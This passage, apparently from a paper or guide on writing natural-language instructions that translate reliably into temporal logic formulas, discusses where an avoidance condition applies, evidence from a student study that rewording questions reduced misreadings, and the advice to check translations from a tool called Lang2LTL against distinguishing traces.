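Here the avoidance condition applies only to C. To apply it to B as well, the writer can move it above the list: "Stay out of A for the next 10 seconds. In that time, reach at least one of B and C."

*Little Tricky Logic* offers some indirect evidence that rewording helps. In the first student group, 18 answers were correct formulas for an unintended reading of the question. For instance, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must be off at the start. After the researchers reworded some questions, the next group gave only one such answer among its 58 formulas. Its members were experienced researchers, though, so the rewording may not explain the whole difference.

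Even a clearly worded instruction can be mistranslated. Lang2LTL translated "alternatively" more accurately than the more familiar "either … or", so a user who rewrites an instruction should still check a distinguishing trace against the new formula.
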